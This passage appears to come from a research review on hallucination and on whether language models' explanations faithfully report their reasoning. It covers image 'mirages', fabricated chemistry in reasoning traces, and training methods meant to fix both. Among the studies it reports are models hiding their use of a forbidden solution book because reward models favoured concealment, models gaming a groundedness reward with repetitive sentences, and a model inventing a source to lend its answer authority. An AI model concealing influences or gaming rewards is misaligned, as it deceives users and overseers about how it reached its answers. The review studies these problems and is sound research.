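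She could find out more by sending the question again without the ECG. If the model returns much the same description, the description does not depend on the ECG and she should disregard it. She could also send another patient's ECG and see whether the details change. This is a cruder version of the test that erased single objects from pictures, but it requires no editing software.

An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that a model ignored the image than an unchanged description is. If both the question and the ECG point to a heart attack, the model may have used the ECG when it had one and reached the same diagnosis from the question alone when it didn't. So Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

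### Signs of a mirage inside the model

A model could also ignore a picture it did receive. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for internal signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture. If the model instead responded that the picture was needed, they labelled the original response not mirage-like.

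Researchers paraphrased each question four ways and looked for pairs of responses to the same picture and nearly the same question that had different labels. They then trained probes to tell the differently labeled responses apart using the model's internal values. On three tests combined, simple probes were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 65% and 52%, so the internal values contained some information that the text did not.

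Other probes used the difference between a model's internal values with and without the picture, and reached 92% and 77%. These results are less impressive than they look, because the labels came from comparing the same two runs, and a model will be in a different state when it writes "I cannot see an image" than when it describes an X-ray.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text and ignores the visual information. In the other, it represents a false picture internally and answers from that. They measured how much the text helps by

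PHI = log p(a | Q) − log p(a | Q₀)

where a is the correct answer, Q is the question and Q₀ is the empty question "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the questions made the correct answer much more probable. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, it was −0.41. They suspect that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve false pictures, since the text offers so little help. But a model can also follow a misleading clue in the text, and the researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis.

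Suppose a model says that a patient has heart failure because the X-ray shows an enlarged heart, when there is no X-ray. If the model based its answer on the wording of the question and added the enlarged heart afterwards, its explanation is both ungrounded and unfaithful. If it had internally represented an enlarged heart and relied on that, the explanation is ungrounded but partly faithful, like the one that cited a smoking habit the model had wrongly assumed. Mirages therefore support the overlap claim only to the extent that models answer from the wording of the question and add the image details afterwards.

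### Catching the mismatch before the answer

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks whether a picture suits the question before the user sees an answer. They tested 14 models on about 19,000 inputs. A quarter had the right picture, and the rest had a black image, a picture from another field, or a different picture from the same field, such as another X-ray.

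They report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, but as a share of all inputs, including those with the right picture. The highest possible rate was therefore 75%, and multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable pictures that a model accepted. The three newest models, all of which now have successors, did as follows:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the picture too | With the detector |
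|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |

The middle column suggests that these models can usually recognize an unsuitable picture but don't act on that recognition unless asked. Weaker models often failed even then.

The figures in the first column are probably too high. The judge checked only whether a response expressed uncertainty, so it would have counted even a correct description of the wrong picture as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues used a judge that also read a caption of the picture. They counted mirages in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses to 45% of unsuitable inputs, compared with 98% in the detector study, although the prompts also differed.

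The detector's main component uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text. It measures how closely parts of the picture match the question at successive layers of CLIP, because a relevant picture should match better in the later layers. Used alone, this component let through 10% of unsuitable pictures. But on the chest X-rays from ReXVQA, its score could not distinguish the right X-ray from another. Doctors most need help catching that mistake, since a black image is easy to spot.

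Some developers test for this problem. Hetzscholdt reports in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that OpenAI found its o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "input hallucinations". Notes on that report, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, describe 500 prompts with gaps such as missing attachments. A companion page, *Section 4a*, mentions dramatic reductions in hallucinated inputs.

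### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn from pictures. During training, a model sees a picture and a question and has to predict the answer. They prove that the best possible model that ignores pictures does worse than the best one that uses them by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the picture V. Suppose 95% of patients in a dataset have a heart of normal size and the X-ray always shows whether the heart is enlarged. A model that ignores the X-rays then loses only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if half the hearts were enlarged. Training therefore does little to make the model use the pictures. It also includes no questions with missing or mismatched pictures, so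 it doesn't teach the model to decline such questions.

Their remedy is to train models on such examples. They paired each training question with its correct picture, a blank image, a wrong picture from the same field and a wrong picture from another field, and trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. Before this, they had trained part of the model to match questions with the right pictures. They applied this method to ten open models, some more than once with different random seeds. In all 15 runs, the mirage rate on unsuitable pictures fell, from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

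As a side effect, models also declined some questions that came with the right picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 3.5% to 25.0% of the time across four runs, and another model did so 44.3% of the time in one run. Most of the remaining mirages occurred when the model received a wrong picture from the same field. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on same-field pictures.

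Further experiments on that model, without the matching stage, show which training examples mattered:

| Training examples | Mirage rate | Proper pictures declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Proper pictures only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Proper pictures, plus unanswerable questions about them | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Proper, blank and both kinds of wrong picture | 6.1% | 22.2% |

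Ordinary training on proper pictures more than doubled the mirage rate. General refusal training did not bring it back to its original level, so the models needed training on the unsuitable pictures themselves. The matching stage alone also raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 45.0% to 72.6%. Better matching of pictures and questions was evidently not enough without training on when to decline, which is a problem for the simplest form of the shared-cause claim.

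The rates are probably overestimates, because human annotators agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts. The benefit may also be narrow, because accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the picture, rose only from 56.2% to 56.7%. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure whether models explained their remaining answers more faithfully, so a lower mirage rate is not evidence for the intervention claim.

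### Right answers about charts, with unsupported explanations

Models also invent details about images they have been given. In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, Dahiya and Saini asked a model 200 questions about charts and checked its explanations for claims that the chart did not support. The model answered nearly all the questions correctly, but 87.1% of its correct answers came with explanations that contained unsupported claims. Training the model first to read charts and then to limit its explanations to what the charts show reduced this to 35.7%. Dahiya and Saini call the property they measured "faithfulness", but it is groundedness, meaning whether the chart supports the explanation.

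An unsupported claim is a poor sign that an answer is wrong when most correct answers also contain one. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are right, and unsupported claims appear in 87.1% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones. An answer with an unsupported claim would still be right 94% of the time. A reader who rejected every such answer would avoid all the errors but also discard most of the correct answers.

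## Fabricated reasoning beside correct answers in chemistry and other tasks

Claims about molecules are easier to grade than claims about charts, because software can establish exactly whether a molecule contains a given group of atoms, while somebody has to judge what a chart supports. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used such software to check the claims in models' reasoning traces. They found that invented claims were nearly as common with right answers as with wrong ones. This is some of the clearest evidence against the prediction claim, that poor explanations signal poor answers, although the scoring method accounts for part of this result.

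### Checking a claim against the molecule

Functional groups are small arrangements of atoms that determine much of a molecule's chemical behaviour. Vinegar, for example, is sour because acetic acid contains a carboxylic acid group. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which acetic acid is CC(=O)O. A language model can therefore read and write molecules much as it does words.

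Li and colleagues tested four open models. Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0 were specially trained in chemistry, and the fourth was a small general model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The twelve tasks included writing a molecule's SMILES from a description in words, describing a molecule in words, and working out which starting materials would produce a given molecule.

A program uses a list of names and synonyms to collect the functional groups that a trace attributes to the molecule. RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, then searches the relevant molecules for each group's pattern of atoms and bonds. When the task is to write a molecule from a description, RDKit searches both the model's answer and the correct answer, and the program also accepts any group that the description names. A claim counts as fabricated only if the group appears in none of these places. In one case, Chem-R's trace mentioned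 nitrogen atoms although the molecule contained none, but the model's final answer was exactly right.

Li and colleagues call traces without fabrications "faithful", but their check measures groundedness. One of the researchers reviewed 257 of the extracted claims without seeing the program's verdicts and found that the program had read 249 correctly. Nobody counted the claims it had missed, so a trace that passed could still contain errors phrased in ways the program doesn't recognize.

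### Right answers with invented chemistry

Chem-R wrote exactly the right molecule for 41% of 3,300 descriptions, and 35% of its traces contained at least one fabricated group. Both were true in 13% of cases, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | No fabrication found | At least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong answer | 37% | 22% |

The answer was right about 37% of the time (13 out of 35) when the trace contained a fabrication and about 43% of the time (28 out of 65) when it didn't. That difference would hardly help a chemist decide which answers to doubt. The gap was much larger when InstructGPT answered questions about short passages, where 14% of answers were right with a fabrication and 93% without one.

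Scoring traces by how much fabrication they contain, instead of whether they contain any, gives a similar result. The correlation between this score and a correct answer was smaller than 0.02 on the same task, and −0.04 and −0.05 on two others. On a set of molecule design and editing tasks, Chem-R was slightly more accurate when its trace contained fabrications.

One reason for the contrast is that InstructGPT's answers followed directly from the facts in its explanations. A molecule, however, has many features, and a model can make one up in its explanation without basing its answer on it.

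Another reason is that the scoring is more lenient towards wrong answers. Suppose the correct molecule contains an ester, but the model decides it contains an amide and writes its answer accordingly. The trace passes the check because the model's own answer contains an amide, even though the amide is the mistake. When an answer is right, the model's molecule and the correct one are the same, so a claimed group can match fewer molecules. A chemist who knew the correct molecules would therefore find more errors in the traces behind wrong answers than the table shows. The weak correlation holds for claims that match nothing in the task, but perhaps not for false claims in general.

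Correct answers with fabricated reasoning fit fairly well with the claim that unfaithful explanations are a kind of hallucination. Chem-R's stated reasoning for a molecule without nitrogen included nitrogen atoms, so it was false about the molecule and probably also about how the model reached its answer.

### Which parts of a trace affect the answer

Li and colleagues wanted to find out how a model can make false chemical claims in its reasoning and still answer correctly. They took reasoning traces that accompanied correct answers, replaced every functional group named in them with a wrong one, and had the model answer again. This made 7% of Chem-R's correct answers wrong, compared with 2.3% when they replaced the names with synonyms.

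Changing a group in the input had a much larger effect. The researchers tried both changes on 669 right answers, and 5% became wrong after the change to the trace, compared with 41% after the change to the input. Across the models and tasks, the ranges were 1–11% for the trace and 16–78% for the input. A different answer after a change to the input is not necessarily a mistake, since the altered description calls for a different molecule. But the comparison shows that the answers depend far more on the input than on the functional groups described in the trace.

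Chem-R relied heavily on the input for its answers but still invented groups in its traces. This complicates the claim that unfaithful explanations and hallucinations both come from relying too little on the input. However, the experiment didn't measure how much the invented claims drew on the input, so relying too little on it could still explain them.

The experiment also doesn't show that claims about functional groups are always unfaithful. Suppose a description mentions a carboxylic acid, the model uses that fact, and the trace repeats it. Changing the word in the trace may have no effect because the model can still read the description, even though the trace correctly reported a fact the model used. This explanation doesn't cover groups that the model had inferred for itself, and changing those also had very little effect.

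Other parts of the trace did matter. Replacing Chem-R's whole trace with one about another molecule made about 30% of right answers wrong. Much of the useful content seems to be in the SMILES fragments that the model often writes before it answers. When Li and colleagues replaced these fragments with a valid but wrong structure, 11.4% of right answers became wrong. Replacing the functional groups in the same traces made only 5.7% wrong.

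A wrong draft did more damage than a blank, which suggests the model was following the draft and not just lacking the information. The effect was about as large in traces that contained only part of the molecule, so Chem-R wasn't simply copying a finished answer.

ChemDFM-R wrote drafts in only 8% of the traces where it answered correctly. Attributions suggest that it relies more on the names of ring structures and the positions of atoms, but the researchers didn't test this by editing those names and positions.

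Li and colleagues describe the trace as a "scratchpad" where the model does some of its work, surrounded by prose that may be false. A chemist would naturally look for the reasons in the sentences about functional groups, but those sentences affect the answer less than any other part of a Chem-R trace.

### Rewarding grounded claims

Chem-R's developers built it from Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. Li and colleagues measured how often each version fabricated claims, then added their own stage to produce Chem-R-Faithful.

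| Stage | Claims that were fabricated |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After imitating worked chemistry examples | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning for right answers (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further rewards for grounded claims (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

These are shares of individual claims across all twelve tasks, so the first figure is unrelated to the 35% of Chem-R's traces that contained a fabrication on the description task.

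Rewarding right answers made no difference to fabrication, which is what one would expect. If two traces lead to the same answer, they earn the same reward, even if one of them is full of inventions. The new reward does distinguish them:

reward = 0.1 · format + 0.4 · answer + 0.4 · (1 − hallucination/100) + 0.2 · grounded claims

The answer term counts only if the trace has no fabrications, so a model that gets the molecule right loses that part of its reward if its trace includes even one fabricated group. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 100 and covers errors in both the trace and the answer. The last term rises with the number of verified groups, up to five, which discourages traces that avoid errors by making no claims.

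After training on 80,000 examples, the model did its tasks at least as well as before, and 84% to 91% of its traces had no detected fabrications, depending on the type of task. These results come from a single training run, and the program that rewarded the model also graded it. The model could have learned to phrase some claims in ways the program doesn't recognize, and the test would miss them.

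Chem-R-Faithful also wrote its complete answer inside the trace more often than Chem-R did (22% versus 14% of the time). Li and colleagues warn that this may be a shortcut, in which the model settles on a structure early and then describes it. The claims in such a trace are grounded, but they don't show how the model reached its answer.

The name "Faithful" is misleading for another reason. In traces with drafts, wrong functional groups changed only 1.8% of Chem-R-Faithful's right answers, compared with 5.7% of Chem-R's. Wrong drafts changed 31.9% of Chem-R-Faithful's right answers and 11.4% of Chem-R's. Chem-R-Faithful described functional groups more accurately, but its answers seem to have depended on those descriptions even less. The training made the traces better grounded, but there is no evidence that it made them more accurate about how the model decides, so it doesn't test the intervention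 claim that more faithful explanations lead to less hallucination.

### Hidden dependence between steps

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, came closer to measuring faithfulness by testing whether each step of a trace depends on the earlier steps it appears to follow from.

When the model worked out the perimeter of a right triangle, its answer of 30 cm followed from the two sides given in the question and the step that found the third side, 13 cm. If the answer also depends heavily on another step, such as an idea the model had abandoned, the trace is misleading about how the model reached it.

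A separate language model marks which earlier steps each step needs. The researchers then calculate how much the needed steps change the model's probabilities for the next step or the answer (D₂), and how much all the other earlier steps change them further (D₁). The score is the share of the dependence that the needed steps don't explain:

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If the needed step contributes 1.9 and the others together contribute 0.1, the answer's unfaithfulness is 5%. The same calculation over all the steps gives a score for the whole trace.

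To check the measure, Liu and colleagues told a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that an expert endorsed a certain answer, and instructed it not to mention the endorsement. The average unfaithfulness of its answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. The measure therefore responds to hidden influences, although the scores remained low.

Across five open models and three sets of questions, models were more uncertain about answers with higher unfaithfulness scores (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). Some of this link probably comes from how the score is defined. When the needed steps already make a model almost certain of its answer, the other steps can change little, so the score tends to be low. The score for the whole trace had no clear link with uncertainty about the answer.

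Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. On questions that required combining several facts, a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same Qwen3 model had a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one about 63% of the time. On both sets of maths problems, the figure was 44%, so right answers tended to have higher scores. Because the relationship reverses between types of question, a user can't rely on a high score to identify a wrong answer.

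Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen3 model to rely more on the needed steps. On one set of maths problems, its traces scored 19.7%, compared with 19.8% after ordinary training on its own correct answers. Also removing irrelevant steps from the training examples lowered the score to 18.3%, still above the 17.3% it scored before any of this training. Accuracy didn't fall, but the changes were too small to show much about what more faithful reasoning would do.

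### Does written reasoning reduce hallucination?

A reasoning trace that explains an answer badly might still help the model reach the correct answer. For factual questions, this benefit seems to depend on how developers train the model.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with versions that don't reason before answering. They used two collections of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and gave the models no documents to consult. The table shows one example of each type of training:

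| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reasoning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitating reasoning only | Llama 3.1 8B and its DeepSeek-R1 version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

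All four models trained with both reinforcement learning and imitation of reasoning were more accurate on both tests. The three models trained only with reinforcement learning each lost accuracy on at least one test, and the five trained only to imitate reasoning lost accuracy on average.

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but accuracy also falls when a model fails to answer. One model trained only with reinforcement learning repeated an invented line from a television series until it ran out of space. That model repeated a faulty line of thought in 15% to 18% of its wrong responses.

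They also looked for answers that contradicted the trace. In one case, a model concluded in its trace that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group, but then answered Fred Hager. Fewer than 5% of the wrong responses from each of the three models they examined had such contradictions, so contradictions can't explain many of the errors.

Yao and colleagues studied models that other developers had already released, and these models also differed in more than the order of their training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper experiment would control the training data. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and Ng, which found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after a model has learned to imitate reasoning. The survey concludes that growing evidence points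 to more hallucination in reasoning models, but that researchers still disagree about models with both stages of training.

Comparing one model with and without reasoning avoids the problem of comparing models that were trained differently. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) made this comparison on TriviaQA with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Reasoning turned 12.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 24.7% to 31.6%. Although accuracy rose overall, more than a fifth of the answers that had been right without reasoning became wrong. Some of these may be random changes that would also occur if the model answered twice in the same mode.

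When the model has the relevant information in front of it, the effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Opus's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% for facts it could read directly from the context, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% for questions about causes and effects. Sonnet showed the same pattern. This may be because careful reading is enough to answer the first type of question, while the second requires the model to imagine what would happen, and a longer reasoning trace gives it more chances to invent something. If the same holds in medicine, reasoning might help a model read the heart patient's record but make it less reliable about how he would respond to a new drug.

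Reasoning models can also answer when they should decline. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Reasoning models often failed to decline at higher rates than smaller general-purpose models did. Six widely used models gave information about things that don't exist 33.4% of the time when asked what the term meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

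### More answers, right and wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published results for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA, an internal test of facts about people. The results seemed to show hallucination getting worse. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test, and doubted that the results deserved dozens of headlines.

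| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

All three models reason before they answer, so the figures can't show that reasoning causes hallucination. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and incorrect ones. The company expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge.

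The last column, which isn't in OpenAI's table, fits this explanation. If both published figures are shares of all the questions, this column shows the share that a model didn't really answer. On that basis, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Kalai and colleagues predict this kind of increase in both right and wrong answers when a test rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that happened with o3.

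The rates for later models look much lower, but they come from different tests. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's December 2025 system card, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. On the difficult questions of AA-Omniscience, by contrast, GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer in 61% of the cases where it didn't give the right one.

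OpenAI has released several newer models since then, and their scores aren't simple to compare either. Fortune (2026) reported that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, had criticized the system card for GPT-6 Astra for not always properly explaining how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Errors that become harder to detect

Reasoning can make the remaining errors more convincing to people and harder for software to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well existing detectors found wrong answers when open models answered with and without step-by-step reasoning.

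On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 80.8% to 91.6%. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers. It gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a lower probability than a randomly chosen right one 80% of the time without reasoning, but only 76% of the time with reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues then tried eight detection methods on four models, using four sets of tasks, three ways of prompting for reasoning and two ways of deciding which answers were wrong. Prompting for reasoning made detection worse in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%), not much more than the roughly half expected if it made no difference.

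Performance fell most for detectors that ask a model to judge its own answer. Asked to name Walter Matthau's first film, one model hallucinated an answer and gave it false authority with the phrase "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". The model's stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

Methods that compare several answers to the same question worked better. In the Matthau case, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 answers, and the disagreement among the answers showed that the model was uncertain.

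The study's title suggests that reasoning hides signs that would otherwise be visible. That may be true of the Matthau answer, but another process could produce the same averages. If reasoning corrects the easy mistakes, those that remain will be harder to detect, even if none has become more convincing.

A user may also be better off with fewer errors, even if a detector catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a detector catches 70% of Llama's errors on MMLU without reasoning and 50% with it. For every 1,000 questions, it would miss about 58 of 192 errors without reasoning and 42 of 84 with it.

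Some warning signs of hallucination are visible in the reasoning trace itself. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked reasoning models about technical standards for the internet. On questions without false premises, traces that led to hallucinations revisited earlier claims about nine times on average, compared with four times in traces that led to right answers. The traces that led to hallucinations also contained about twice as many expressions of hesitation, such as "but wait".

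The models often ended up more committed to a false claim after these second thoughts, which people might mistake for careful checking. Correcting the errors in the traces reversed only 22.5% of the hallucinated outcomes. Harder questions may have caused some of both the second thoughts and the errors. Even so, a reader who sees a model repeatedly return to the same claim has a good reason to check it.

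## Making explanations more faithful and checking whether hallucination falls

Several groups have made models' explanations more faithful, mostly by changing what they reward during training. Few also tested the intervention claim's prediction that hallucination would fall as a result.

Other researchers have rewarded groundedness instead. A model could earn that reward by citing the heart patient's high cholesterol, whereas a reward for disclosure would require it to cite his age, which determined the rating.

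### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual test into a reward. They edited a question, compared the model's answers before and after, and had the model explain its new answer. The reward was

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the edit changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the edit. A model that mentioned every edit would gain nothing, because the researchers chose the data so that half the edits changed the answer. Such a model would earn an average of 0.5, as would one that never mentioned any.

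Some edits inserted a random adjective or adverb, such as "secretly". Others suggested a wrong answer, for instance by saying that the user's teacher believed it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions from e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. They then measured Phi-CCT on held-out questions from these datasets and on two new datasets. Phi-CCT is the correlation between whether edits changed the answer and whether explanations mentioned them.

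| Model and kind of edit | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, suggested answers | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested answers | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The improvement on familiar datasets is large. The highest score, 0.691, is an exception among the results on new datasets. Disclosure of random words hardly carried over to these datasets. Disclosure of suggested answers may carry over better because the suggestions all come from a short list of templates, which a model can learn to recognize in any question.

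Training on one kind of edit helped little with the other. The best result was 0.178, for Llama, though the paper's text and results table differ on which kind of edit the model was trained on. A model that had learned to monitor its own decisions should have done better. A doctor would want the model to disclose the influence of a cardiologist's opinion even if it had been trained only on inserted adverbs.

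Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training, in which a model imitates labelled examples, to teach models to predict whether an edit had changed their answer. On familiar datasets, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's predictions and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words, and from −0.049 to 0.592 for suggested answers. But when explaining an answer, these models often gave generic reasons or wrote that the word had not affected the decision, so being able to detect an influence was evidently not enough to make them state it. Training models to disclose influences with reinforcement learning, however, slightly improved their ability to detect them.

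Some of the improvement in disclosure may be superficial, since explanations are scored on whether they contain particular words. In one example, Qwen3-8B changed its answer from "yes" to "maybe" when the researchers inserted "smilingly" into a sentence about a model doing a photo shoot. Before training, its explanation that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling" scored zero, even though it tells a reader what mattered. A trained version repeated the word "smilingly" and scored one. The researchers also judged each edit's influence from the model's answers before training, and didn't measure how much its answers changed afterwards.

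They did not measure hallucination either, and their reward, like the counterfactual test, ignores whether the rest of the explanation is true.

Supervised training on example explanations can also make a model's explanations more faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's answer. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labelled negative, that word might be "hate". They then trained the model to name such words.

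A 13-billion-parameter model labelled short messages by sentiment and named an important word in each. Hiding that word changed the model's label 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards, so the label still usually stayed the same. Training on the correct labels alone had almost no effect. Models trained to name an important word also got better at replacing it to reverse the label, so the skill carried over between styles of explanation.

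### How preference training can reward concealment

Ordinary training can make explanations less faithful. In preference training, a chatbot learns to write responses that people would rate highly, and a second model, the reward model, often provides the ratings instead of people. The reward model receives only the response, so it can't determine whether an explanation is faithful.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use them. The reward models gave higher scores to correct answers that did not mention using the book. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

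In a second task, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone with a particular job, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right answer only when it could see the solution, or the stereotypical answer only when it could see the job, and the explanation didn't mention this.

To fix this, they ran each prompt again without the solution or the job title. If the answer had depended on the removed information, they added a sentence saying so to the original response before the reward model scored it. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after training with each of two reward models, using the more selective version of the fix.

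| Training | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Smaller reward model with the remedy | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger reward model with the remedy | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Preference training clearly made explanations less faithful in only one of the four comparisons here. The harm was more consistent on maths when the researchers sampled 16 responses and took the majority. With this method, preference training raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 27.2% to about 34%, and the remedy lowered it only to about 32%.

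The remedy probably works mainly by discouraging models from using what they were told to ignore. The researchers add the admission even if the model has already made one, so a model gains little by admitting that it used the solution and more by not using it. This can make explanations more faithful because there is less to conceal. But the remedy wouldn't suit information that a doctor wants the model to use, such as the patient's age.

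A model that copies a solution and presents it as its own work may well invent some of the steps, but Ferreira and colleagues did not count invented steps or report hallucination rates.

### Rewarding steps that the document supports

Another approach is to reward the contents of a reasoning trace directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* did this with small models that answered questions about supplied documents. On a set of news questions, 67% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were grounded, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences.

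That standard is strict because one unsupported sentence anywhere in a trace counts as a failure. In a second check, the researchers looked only at the sentences that most affected the answer, which they identified by hiding sentences one at a time. In 39% of traces, none of these sentences contained an unsupported claim.

The FaithRL method uses a separate model to check each sentence of a trace against the document. A sentence scores 1 if the document supports it and the final answer is right, and −1 otherwise.

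Models soon learned to exploit this reward. When asked which of two films had the older director, one model kept restating who had directed each film and never compared the directors' ages. Its sentences were mostly true but did not help answer the question. FaithRL therefore also penalizes repetition.

It adds a resampling step too. When the checking model finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue again from there. If the original trace earns R and the new one earns R′, training on both is equivalent to giving

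shared beginning: (R + R′)/2
original ending: −(R′ − R)/2
new ending: (R′ − R)/2

For example, if the original trace scores −1 and the new one scores 1, their shared beginning gets 0 and their endings get −1 and 1. The model therefore learns mainly from the point where the traces diverge.

The table shows the share of answers that the document supported, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Model | Before this training | Rewarded only for right answers | FaithRL |
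|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

FaithRL made answers more grounded in all three models, though only slightly in the Qwen models. Rewarding only correct answers made answers more grounded in one model and less grounded in the other two, especially Qwen3-1.7B. FaithRL also made answers more accurate. Their overlap score against the reference answers rose from 44.9 to 62.3 for the 1.5B model and by about 4 to 5 points for the others.

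The traces improved more than the answers. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the 1.5B model's traces fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for right answers and from 40.6% to 13.9% for wrong ones. Rewarding only right answers improved this model's answers but made its traces less grounded. For Chem-R, the chemistry model, the same kind of reward left the fabrication rate unchanged.

These results are somewhat more convincing than those for Chem-R-Faithful, because the grading model was different from the one that supplied the rewards. They also show that improving a trace does not necessarily improve the answer. When the researchers removed the resampling and kept the sentence rewards, only 67.2% of the 1.5B model's answers were grounded, about the same as before training.

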